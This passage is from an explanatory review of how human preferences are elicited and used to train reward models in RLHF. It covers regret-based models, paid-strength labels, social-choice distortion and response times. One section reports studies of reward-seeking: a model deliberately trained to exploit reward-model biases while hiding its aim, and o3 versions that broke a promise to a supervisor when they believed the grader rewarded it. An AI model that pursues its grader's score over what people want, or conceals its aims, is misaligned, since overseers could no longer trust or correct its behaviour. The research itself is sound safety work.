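Peng and colleagues compared three question types with 36 people, 12 for each type. Each person answered 30 questions. Reward models learned faster from choices combined with feature judgements and descriptions than from choices alone, especially when only a few features mattered.

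People who judged every feature without describing their reasons took longer and found the task harder and more frustrating than those who only made choices. People who also described their reasons showed no significant increase in time, reported difficulty or frustration. This is odd because they had more to do, but with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real increase in effort.

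The researchers also gave participants scoring rules and taught them to work out how tasty each mushroom was, rather than asking for their own tastes. The experiment therefore tests whether people can pass on preferences they know exactly, which is easier than describing preferences they have never put into words. A second test, on flight booking, used real written descriptions of invented preferences, and the method again learned faster than from choices alone.

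Outside the laboratory, a person's silence about a feature is weaker evidence that they don't care about it. Suppose a traveller who values time at $20 an hour chooses a 25-hour flight for $550 over a 30-hour flight for $700 and explains, "It's faster." The traveller doesn't mention price because the faster flight is also cheaper. The method would swap the prices and infer that the traveller also prefers a 25-hour flight for $700 to a 30-hour flight for $550. That is wrong, because the faster flight would then cost $150 more and save only $100 worth of time.

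### Judging rewards or judging decisions

Researchers using RLHF usually assume that people comparing fragments of a longer task prefer the one with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. For example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. Under the usual assumption, people would prefer the first clip because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far, but most would probably prefer the second.

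Knox and colleagues measure decision quality by regret, which is how much a fragment falls short of the best possible course of action. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the fragment + best total from the end)

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step costs 1 point. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50-50 split. The regret of driving towards the destination is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of driving away is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the logit formula uses regret instead of total reward, the chance that someone prefers the first clip is 98%.

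The wrong assumption can reverse what a system learns. If clips are equally long, adding 2 points to the reward for every step leaves the difference between their totals unchanged, so comparisons based on total reward can't rule this change out. But each step would then earn 1 point instead of costing 1, and the best strategy would be to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, comparisons based on regret identify a reward function that leads to the correct best behaviour.

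Fifty people who had learned the rules of a delivery game made 1,812 judgements. The regret model predicted these judgements better than the total reward model, with average losses per comparison of 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Neither model described people well. Systems trained with the regret model also tended to perform better.

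Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later tried training people to fit a preference model instead of changing the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, they taught participants to compare clips by either total reward or regret. In the game used for the lessons, each group's answers moved towards the model it had learned. In a new game, the lessons on total reward still had an effect, but those on regret did not. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them out.

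Changing only the wording of the question sometimes helped, but not for every model in every setting. Better agreement with the model did not guarantee a better system, because answers from people taught to use total reward produced comparatively poor results.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend such training to change how people express their preferences, but not the preferences themselves. They could check the results because they had told participants how the game awarded points. This check is impossible when people judge by their own values, so training could make their answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

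The distinction has mattered less for language models because people usually judge a single complete reply. It will matter more if people start comparing parts of long tasks, such as the first hour of an AI agent's work on software.

### Optimising against an imperfect reward model

Reinforcement learning searches for outputs with high scores, which include outputs that the reward model overrates. Suppose each reply's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 replies will score about 3.5 points above average, but its true value will be only about 1.8 above. With a worse reward model, whose errors are twice as large, its score rises to about 5.6 points above average while its true value falls to about 1.1.

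Errors that favour a particular kind of reply are more dangerous than random ones. If a reward model overrates confident replies, training can make every reply confident, including the wrong ones. New human feedback helps because people can give the behaviour low ratings before it spreads. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

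A system could also learn about the reward process and deliberately target its flaws. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that does this, exploiting biases in RLHF reward models while concealing its aim. They trained it to behave this way to test detection methods, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training has the same effect.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for signs of such behaviour in models that nobody had trained to show it. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They asked whether the model was trying to do what users and developers wanted or what it believed its grader would reward. These motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers needed a way to tell them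 apart.

The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. They used training instead of a prompt to teach these claims because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

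| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, even against the leadership's wishes. A safety tester might see its 9% as good behaviour, but its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. In tests of harmless coding style choices, the tendency to follow the grader also grew during training, while the influence of other authorities changed little.

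*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, includes a simpler example. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

This study used an automated scorer rather than a reward model fitted to human judgements, and it tested versions of o3 that had no safety training. Its results therefore don't show how strongly RLHF encourages the same behaviour. But while any scorer, including a reward model, favours what people want, an AI that cares about people's preferences and one that cares about its score can act identically, so comparing more of their outputs cannot tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing bad behaviour may then change only what the model believes its grader rewards.

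## Measuring how strongly people prefer one answer to another

A reward model learns from comparisons which of two replies people prefer. Developers also need to know which improvements matter most, because training that improves an assistant's replies to some requests can make others worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* gives an example in which one version of an assistant corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100, while another leaves the error but improves the style of two other replies, which is worth 0.2 each. The first version is clearly better, but the second wins two of the three comparisons.

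### Why comparisons can't settle trade-offs

In that paper, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum prove that no training method can always pick the best version of a model from such comparisons alone. Their proof uses only two versions and two requests. Suppose version 1 gives better medical advice and version 2 writes a better poem. Ann and Ben agree on both points, but Ann cares more about medical advice and prefers version 1 overall, while Ben cares more about poems and prefers version 2. Their comparisons are identical, so a method that uses only those comparisons must pick the same version for both and will be wrong for one of them.

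The result applies to comparisons between replies to the same request. Asking Ann to choose between the two versions as a whole would show which she prefers, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that a person might need weeks to compare two real chatbots this way. Comparing replies would also be enough if a single version could give the preferred reply to every request. To see whether training involves trade-offs in practice, the researchers tracked 100 test comparisons while training a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the model fit 27% of the comparisons worse at the end than at the start.

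### Why Bradley–Terry doesn't supply the missing strengths

The Bradley–Terry model infers how strongly people prefer one reply to another from how often they choose each. But a reply with an obvious spelling mistake and a reply with a dangerous medical error could each lose 99% of comparisons with its corrected version. The model would then assign both corrections the same value, ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6.

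This happens because the model assumes that people's errors have the same typical size in every comparison. People rarely misjudge a spelling mistake, so even a small difference in value leads to almost unanimous choices. A reply with a dangerous medical error might even lose less often than one with a spelling mistake, if some labellers don't know enough medicine to notice the error. Real data sets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of replies, so a reward model has to estimate how often each reply would win from similar pairs.

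The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors in judging a given pair follow a logistic distribution, but it doesn't restrict how differences in value vary from one pair to the next. This makes a further argument by Whitfill and Slocum less convincing. They collected the amounts people would pay for better replies, found that these amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, and took this as evidence against the model.

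### Asking labellers for amounts

Their remedy is to ask labellers the most they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. Developers can then fit a reward function r by minimising the sum, over all pairs, of

[r(better reply) − r(worse reply) − amount]²

If a labeller says they would pay $5 for one improvement and $1 for another, the first counts as much as five of the second. With unlimited accurate answers, this method always picks the best available version, as long as value is linear in money.

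Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave amounts for how strongly they preferred one reply to another in more than 25,000 pairs. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing the better reply. The amounts look sensible in the researchers' examples. On their scale, a full answer to a question about data structures was worth 6.34 more than a reply that just said "#NAME?", while a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13 more than a casual one.

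The researchers then compared training on amounts with training on comparisons. In 401 small trials, labellers judged two versions of a model that differed on three requests, and also said which version they preferred overall. Training on amounts picked the preferred version 90.3% of the time, against 83.3% for comparisons. The methods disagreed in 48 trials. Amounts were right in 44 of these and comparisons in 16, counting both as right when the labeller had no overall preference. This is the most direct evidence that amounts help, but the researchers had piloted several versions of the test and expanded one that looked promising, which makes a lucky result more likely.

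A second test used simulated preferences, with an existing reward model as the true value function. Pairs of replies were labelled either with the difference in score or only with the winner. A language model trained on the differences finished with an average score 50% higher than one trained on the winners. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than the winner-trained model did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that labels of preference strength would be worth collecting even if developers could afford only a tenth as many of them as winner-only labels. The step counts support a figure closer to a seventh, and the simulated labels contained none of the errors that people make.

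The last test used the real amounts to train a small language model, and compared it with a copy trained on comparisons.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 in a standard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

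As the theory predicts, training on amounts made the model more accurate on substance and less accurate on style. But guessing would rank half the pairs correctly, so neither model had learned much about the labellers' preferences. The results also depended on how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. When this restriction was a tenth as strong, accuracy was 65% after training on amounts and 50% after training on comparisons. When it was 2.5 times as strong, accuracy was 34% for both.

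The payments were hypothetical, so labellers may have overstated them, but this matters less here than in a cost–benefit analysis. If labellers double every amount, the ratios between improvements stay the same, and the same version is still best. The ratios would change if people overstated large amounts more than small ones, as Murphy and colleagues' results suggest they do. There were also just five labellers, and they agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of pairs used to check consistency. They earned bonuses for agreement, which gave them a reason to guess the most common answer rather than report their own.

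A dollar also matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, so someone who names $10 and $2 has the same influence as someone who names $1 and 20 cents. This removes the effect of wealth, but also any real difference in how much the two people care. The researchers avoid the question of whose preferences should count more by assuming that the goal is to satisfy only the developer.

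### When people disagree

Suppose a travel assistant must send the same reply to everyone who asks about a certain route. Reply A gives only the flight times. Reply B begins with a page about visa rules. Reply C gives the flight times and a one-line visa warning. Three equally large groups use the assistant, and everyone always chooses the reply they value more.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
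|---|---|---|---|
| Value to business travellers | $10 | $4 | $8 |
| Value to holidaymakers | $10 | $6 | $8 |
| Value to travellers who need a visa | $0 | $30 | $28 |
| Average value | $6.67 | $13.33 | $14.67 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 67% | 33% | 50% |

Reply C has the highest average value and A the lowest. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's comparisons scores A at 0.47, C at 0 and B at −0.47, so training would favour A. The comparisons show that two thirds of people prefer A to C, but not that A is worth only $2 more than C to those people and $28 less to the others.

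Averaging these amounts assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If the travellers who need a visa were so poor that they could offer only a tenth as much, C's average would fall to $6.27 and A would come first.

The model's ranking matches that of a Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it. With one voter from each group, A gets four points, C three and B two. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the rankings always match when developers pool unlimited comparisons, sample every pair equally often and let the model give each option any score.

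*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that an option that wins more often must have a higher score. The loss is lowest when each option's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual win rate. In the travel example, the model predicts that A will beat C 61% of the time and beat B 72% of the time, which averages to the actual 67%. Raising an option's score always raises its predicted average, so matching a higher actual win rate requires a higher score.

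Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as whether a traveller needs a visa. It doesn't always cause harm. If people's values vary around the average in the same way for every option, and independently across options, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value. A Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences, which can stop a few people from deciding for everyone.

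However, a Borda count can reward dishonesty. If travellers who need a visa made up slightly more than a third of users, they could make C win by pretending to prefer it to B.

The ranking can also depend on how many versions of a reply the data set contains. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply X to Y, 70% prefer X to Z, and 80% prefer Y to Z. X wins 65% of its comparisons on average and Y wins 60%. If the developer adds two rewordings of Z, X's average rises to 67.5% but Y's rises to 70%, so Y overtakes X even though people's preferences are the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to replies that are similar to many others, but developers must first decide which replies count as similar.

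Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effects of hidden context using data from Anthropic, in which labellers chose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They checked how reward models scored replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. A model trained only on judgements of harm scored the harmful reply higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of judgement.

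The researchers also trained two reward models that estimate a range of values for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range can be a sign that a reply is good by one standard and bad by another. With the better of the two models, scoring each reply by the bottom of its range reduced the preference for harmful replies to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

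### How much value pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by dividing the highest average value a system could achieve by the average value it does achieve. In the travel example, the ratio is 14.67/6.67 = 2.2. The paper calls the worst possible ratio for a training method its distortion.

In the travel example people never made mistakes, but random errors can reveal something about the strength of preferences. Even so, some loss is unavoidable. Let values run from 0 to 1, and let μ again measure how reliably people choose the option they value more. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

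(μ/2) × (1 + exp(−μ)) / (1 − exp(−μ))

This is 1.08 when μ is 1, 2.5 when μ is 5, and 10 when μ is 20, as in the flight example.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences. Suppose μ is 5, and 20% of people value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0. The remaining 80% value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. The minority choose the special reply over any other 99.3% of the time, and the majority choose it 37.8% of the time. Every reply, including the special one, therefore wins half its comparisons overall, so no method can identify the special reply from the comparisons, even though its average value is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

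When μ is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice this minimum, even if developers let the model move as far as they like from its starting point. An alternative called Nash learning achieves the minimum by looking for a mix of replies that no other mix beats more than half the time. But a method with the best worst case can still do badly in a particular case. In the travel example, A beats each of the other replies two thirds of the time, so Nash learning would also choose A.

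Gölz and colleagues prove that when developers keep a model close to its starting point, as they usually do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with μ. Their example depends on most comparisons involving a reply that the starting model almost never gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* and reach a more favourable conclusion about RLHF.

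A similar loss can occur even if everyone agrees. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats requests, rather than people, as the voters. A model that can't tell easy problems from hard ones has to use the same approach for both. Rechecking its work wastes a little time on most problems but prevents serious mistakes on a few, so rechecking could lose most comparisons and still be the best approach overall.

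To test this, the researchers paired two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one that reconsidered earlier steps and one that didn't. An AI system standing in for a human labeller preferred the more direct answer in a large majority of cases. Because both answers were correct, these comparisons couldn't show the benefit of rechecking.

### Questions that reveal strength

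Developers may not need to measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem showing that adding a few questions about value to comparisons can keep distortion below a fixed limit. The number of these questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. A simpler approach is to tell labellers to mark a tie unless one answer is much better, but this discards small differences that might add up.

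Graded comparisons let labellers say that a reply is "slightly better" or "much better". The developer must then decide how many slight improvements equal a large one, and the choice of numbers can matter as much as it does in the Analytic Hierarchy Process. For this reason, Whitfill and Slocum prefer to measure strength of preference in money rather than on rating scales.

They suggest lottery questions for future research. A labeller could choose either two certain improvements in style or a small chance of correcting the medical error. With the values in their example, the options would be equally good at a 0.4% chance, because 0.004 × 100 = 0.2 + 0.2. Labellers wouldn't have to name a price, so their wealth should matter less. But their answers would also depend on their attitudes to risk, and they may struggle to imagine a 0.4% chance.

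Asking each person for two comparisons can also help measure how strong preferences are. If a population splits evenly between two replies, everyone might be indifferent, or half might strongly prefer one reply and half the other. Asking the same question twice would distinguish these cases if people didn't remember their first answers, because indifferent people would contradict themselves half the time and people with strong preferences almost never would. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across a population. Asking each person to choose the best of three replies can provide similar information.

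Response time may provide the same information without an extra question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people gather noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. If the threshold is 1, an indifferent person takes 1 unit of time on average, while someone whose values for the two options differ by 2 takes 0.48. Fast choices therefore indicate strong preferences. The paper proves that choices and response times together reveal the population's average preference, even if people are anonymous and each makes only one choice.

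The method worked on simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later payments, where estimates from choices alone stayed biased no matter how much data the researchers used. It assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so it could mistake a hasty labeller for one with strong preferences. Response times also include the time spent reading, which is longer for long replies. Standard data sets for training language models don't yet record response times.

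Another approach is to give different groups different replies. If the travel assistant sent A to business travellers and holidaymakers and B to people who need a visa, the average value would be $16.67, higher than for any single reply. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that does this for groups that may overlap. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, the best single policy would have provided 1.08 times as much value as their method and 1.28 times as much as Nash learning.

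The developer has to choose the groups in advance, and the method helps little if group membership doesn't predict people's preferences. Separate replies are also impossible when everyone must share the same outcome, such as a restored wetland or a rule for allocating kidneys.

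## Spending a limited budget of human effort

In ten hours of labelling, a developer could collect about 600 quick judgements of short replies, or about 100 with a spoken explanation of each. The better choice is the one that reveals more about people's preferences per minute, even if the other reveals more per question.

### What an answer costs

Writing the questions, testing them and building the survey takes the same effort however many people take part. The rest of the effort grows with the number of people, and depends on how many answers each person gives, how long an answer takes, and how much time an analyst spends on each person. When people find a question hard, they make more errors, so it takes more answers to reach the same precision.

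Suppose an analyst can learn a traveller's preferences in a two-hour interview, which takes four hours of human time, counting both people. A choice experiment takes the analyst 80 hours to design and analyse, but each traveller only 20 minutes to complete. Interviewing ten travellers takes 40 hours, compared with 83 for the choice experiment. With 1,000 travellers, the interviews take 4,000 hours and the choice experiment 413. The choice experiment takes less time overall once there are at least 22 travellers.

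In the kidney study, people made 28 choices in about seven minutes, or one every 15 seconds. At that pace, a traveller could make 80 simple choices in 20 minutes, enough to estimate the value of an hour to within about $5 under the earlier assumptions.

### What ten hours buys

Comparing long texts takes much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to read a difficult question about a document and compare two long replies. This took 419 seconds on average. When people also marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons, it took 455 seconds, or 9% longer, probably because they spent most of their time reading and thinking about the replies. Collecting willingness-to-pay labels adds a similar 6–10%.

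A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers treated each new version as better than the one before. People marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per reply, so one comparison of two replies could produce 1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4 training pairs.

Spoken explanations take more of annotators' time. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless, or called it a tie. A judgement took about 57 seconds. The annotators later watched a replay of what they had done on screen and explained their reasoning aloud, which took an average of 275 seconds for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness.

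| Task | Average seconds | What ten hours buys |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two long replies | 419 | 86 comparisons |
| Compare them and mark passages | 455 | 79 comparisons, or about 820 training pairs |
| Judge two chatbot replies | 57 | About 630 judgements |
| Judge them and explain aloud | 349 | About 100 explained judgements |

The 820 pairs contain less information than 820 separate judgements. About ten at a time come from one person reading one pair of replies, so if that person misunderstood the document, the mistake could affect all ten. Nobody checked that each rewrite was an improvement, either. A standard formula for clustered data gives a rough idea of the loss:

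effective number = pairs / [1 + (pairs per comparison − 1) × correlation]

If errors in pairs from the same comparison have a correlation of 0.5, the 820 pairs carry as much information as about 144 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, they carry only as much as 79, fewer than the 86 ordinary comparisons that ten hours would have produced.

CH-Wang and colleagues' training results also suggest that the number of pairs matters little. They had people compare the trained models' replies and converted the judgments into Elo ratings, a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

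| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1,465 |
| First rewrite only | 277 | 1,525 |
| Original and fully rewritten reply | 277 | 1,612 |
| Step-by-step rewrites, reduced sample | 277 | 1,620 |
| Step-by-step rewrites, all | 1,303 | 1,634 |

The model trained on all the rewrites should beat the one trained on ordinary comparisons about 73% of the time. Using 1,303 pairs instead of 277 added only 14 points, which was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit came from what the pairs contained. Marking passages looks like a good use of an extra 36 seconds, at least for the small model in this experiment.

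### Choosing the next question

A researcher can also get more from each minute by choosing questions according to what the person has already said. A common rule is to pick the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if we knew the person's preferences

For a choice between two options, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

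where p is the chance that the person picks the first option. The unit is the bit. A 50-50 choice has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a certain one has 0.

In the earlier example, an hour is equally likely to be worth $10 or $20 to the traveller, and each dollar counts for 0.02 on the model's scale. The chance of picking flight A over flight B was 73% at $20 an hour and 27% at $10. The average is 50%, so the information gain is H(0.50) − H(0.73) = 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 bits. The table compares this with three other questions.

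| Question | Picks the first if an hour is worth $20 | Picks the first if it is worth $10 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 hours for $700, or 26 hours for $685? | 52% | 48% | 0.002 bits |
| 25 hours for $700, or 35 hours for $550? | 73% | 27% | 0.16 bits |
| 20 hours for $850, or 40 hours for $550? | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| 20 hours for $500, or 40 hours for $550? | 99.99% | 99.3% | 0.003 bits |

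The researcher would learn almost nothing from the last question, because everyone would choose the faster, cheaper flight. The researcher can't predict the answer to the first question, but would learn almost nothing from it either, because it is so hard that the traveller would be close to guessing. The third question works best because the traveller knows the answer and the researcher doesn't.

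### Why a model may ask questions people can't answer

Some methods choose questions based only on the researcher's uncertainty, so they can't distinguish between the first three questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. If people never made mistakes, the best question would split the range in half, for example by asking whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but real people can't tell those speeds apart. The paper also proves that under volume removal, a popular method, no question scores higher than a choice between two identical options.

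Expected information gain avoids this because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people using a real robot. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier to answer. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions.

The calculation's accuracy depends on its model of human error. In that model, a choice is hard when the options are close in value, but long descriptions or an upsetting subject can also make it hard. Some difficulty is worth accepting, because in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment two hard choices predicted later choices as well as a written prompt did.

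Researchers can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. If the traveller picks the 20-hour flight in the third question, the probability that an hour is worth $20 rises to 88%. A fourth question with the same trade-off would then gain 0.21 bits, and if the traveller again chose the faster flight, a fifth would gain only 0.04. A researcher who thinks a question must gain at least 0.1 bits to justify the effort should therefore stop after the fourth. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal in their model, because if even the best next question doesn't justify the effort, asking several more can't be worthwhile on average.

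Sometimes the person should decide when to give feedback. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this in virtual reality with a robot that moved near people. Feedback that people volunteered was a better measure of how safe they felt than feedback the system requested.

### Information per second

Questions that take longer to answer should provide more information, so *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides each question's expected information gain by its expected response time. The main task was to teach a system which words people consider positive or negative. A person could label one word, pick the most positive or most negative word from a list and label it, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end.

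The researchers timed people recruited online, keeping data from 83 for picking and 63 for ranking. For a list of n words, the average times in seconds were approximately

picking: 4.01 + 0.63n

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n

Each extra word therefore adds about seven times as much time to a ranking as to a pick. The table shows the results for lists of four. The maximum information is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. For example, four words can be ordered in 24 ways and the dividing line can go in five places, which makes 120 possible answers, or 6.9 bits.

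| Question | Seconds | Maximum bits | Maximum bits per second | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1 | 0.23 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick from four and label | 6.5 | 3 | 0.46 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the line | 17.3 | 6.9 | 0.40 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer questions than labelling but took only 42% less time, and picking was slightly faster than ranking. The best list length also depends on whether the researcher counts questions or time, because picking from ten words gave the system more information per question than picking from three, but less per second.

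Real answers contain errors and are partly predictable, so they provide less than the maximum information. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated the actual gain and found that ranking ten words gave the most information per second. They report that choosing questions this way cut learning time by more than 57% compared with using labels alone. The response times came from real people, but the answers used to train the system came from simulated annotators based on existing ratings. The simulation did not include fatigue, though a person ranking ten words every 44 seconds would probably get tired. In one of their calculations, which used different response times, the best question was a choice between only two words.

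### Tournaments and groups

In a Swiss chess tournament, players face opponents with similar scores, so few games are mismatches. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) applies this idea to preference data. The method favors pairs with a high p × (1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. This value is highest when the items are evenly matched. In simulations with 100 items, the method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. The researchers estimate that their method saves about 86% of comparisons.

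However, the simulation involved no people and assumed that every comparison took the same effort. The product p × (1 − p) is highest for a 50-50 choice, so it gives the first three flight questions the same score. A person might take much longer to judge the close pairs this method tends to select. The method also works in rounds, so the developer has to process each set of answers before choosing the next pairs.

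People can instead compare groups of behaviours. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface that arranges clips of a simulated robot in a tree, with similar behaviours grouped together. The user picks two groups and chooses the better one, which yields several pairwise preferences at once.

Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes comparing groups with this interface and 21 minutes comparing single pairs. They provided 86.7% more preferences with groups, and 10.8% of their group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The researchers could count errors because they had told participants what the robot should do. The robots trained on group comparisons earned 61% more reward on average, but with ten users the difference could have been due to chance.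 Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and the pairwise one as easier to use.

As with the rewritten replies, the extra preferences aren't independent. In a simulation where every method supplied the same number of preferences, groups chosen by an algorithm produced robots that performed worse than those trained on single pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user did somewhat better than pairs, though the difference wasn't significant. This user could also see the groups' true average rewards, which real users have to work out by watching the clips.

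### Using response times

A computer can record how long each choice takes at almost no cost and without interrupting anyone, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out. The model described earlier, in which people gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, is called the drift-diffusion model. After time t, the balance of evidence is

d × t + random noise

where d is the difference in value between the options. The person picks one option when the balance reaches ½ and the other when it reaches −½. The chance P of picking the better option is then 1/(1 + exp(−d)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average time is (2P − 1)/(2d). Rearranging gives

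d = (2P − 1) / (2 × average time)

Response times help most when choices are nearly unanimous. If d is 5, the person picks the better option 99.3% of the time, and if d is 10, 99.995% of the time. It could take hundreds of choices to tell these cases apart, but the average decision takes about half as long when d is 10.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this model to adapt a system to a new person's preferences from a few examples. It proves that choices alone are not always enough for this and that adding response times solves the problem. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats response time as a sign of preference strength, but doesn't model the full distribution of times.

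Recorded times also include reading and interruptions, which could take longer than the decision itself when someone spends seven minutes comparing two long replies. He et al. found that giving language models detailed logs of annotators' clicks, scrolling and pauses made predictions of the annotators' judgements worse on average. They suggest that simpler measures, such as the total time spent on each reply, might be more useful.

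### How demanding people find each method

Response time doesn't measure how a question feels to answer. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025) asked 123 people to imagine choosing a treatment for a severe, progressive disease and to try five methods. Four appear earlier: dividing 100 points, best–worst choices (here among attributes rather than treatments), time trade-offs and standard gambles. The fifth, PAPRIKA, asks people to choose between treatments that differ in only two attributes, such as a more effective monthly infusion and a less effective daily pill.

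Participants rated their agreement with statements about each method from 1 to 5.

| Method | Let me express my preference | Too complex | Hope my doctor will use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPRIKA | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Standard gamble | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Time trade-off | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Dividing points | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Best–worst choices | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

People liked the two simplest methods least. They found PAPRIKA as complex as the time trade-off and standard gamble, which involve questions about lost years of life and death, but felt that PAPRIKA let them express more. In written comments, three people called the time trade-off and standard gamble too theoretical or distressing, and two said that PAPRIKA was useful but required close reading.

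These ratings probably understate how difficult the methods are for patients in general. Only 48% of those who started the survey finished it, and people who found it too hard may have been more likely to give up. About 60% of participants had a university degree. People in poor health generally found the methods more complex, and they are also the most likely to face such decisions. ISPOR's *Unlocking Patient Preferences* warns that some methods can be slow or mentally demanding, especially for patients with limited health literacy or under stress. Fusiak and colleagues also didn't test whether the method people liked best measured their preferences most accurately.

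### Letting a language model answer instead

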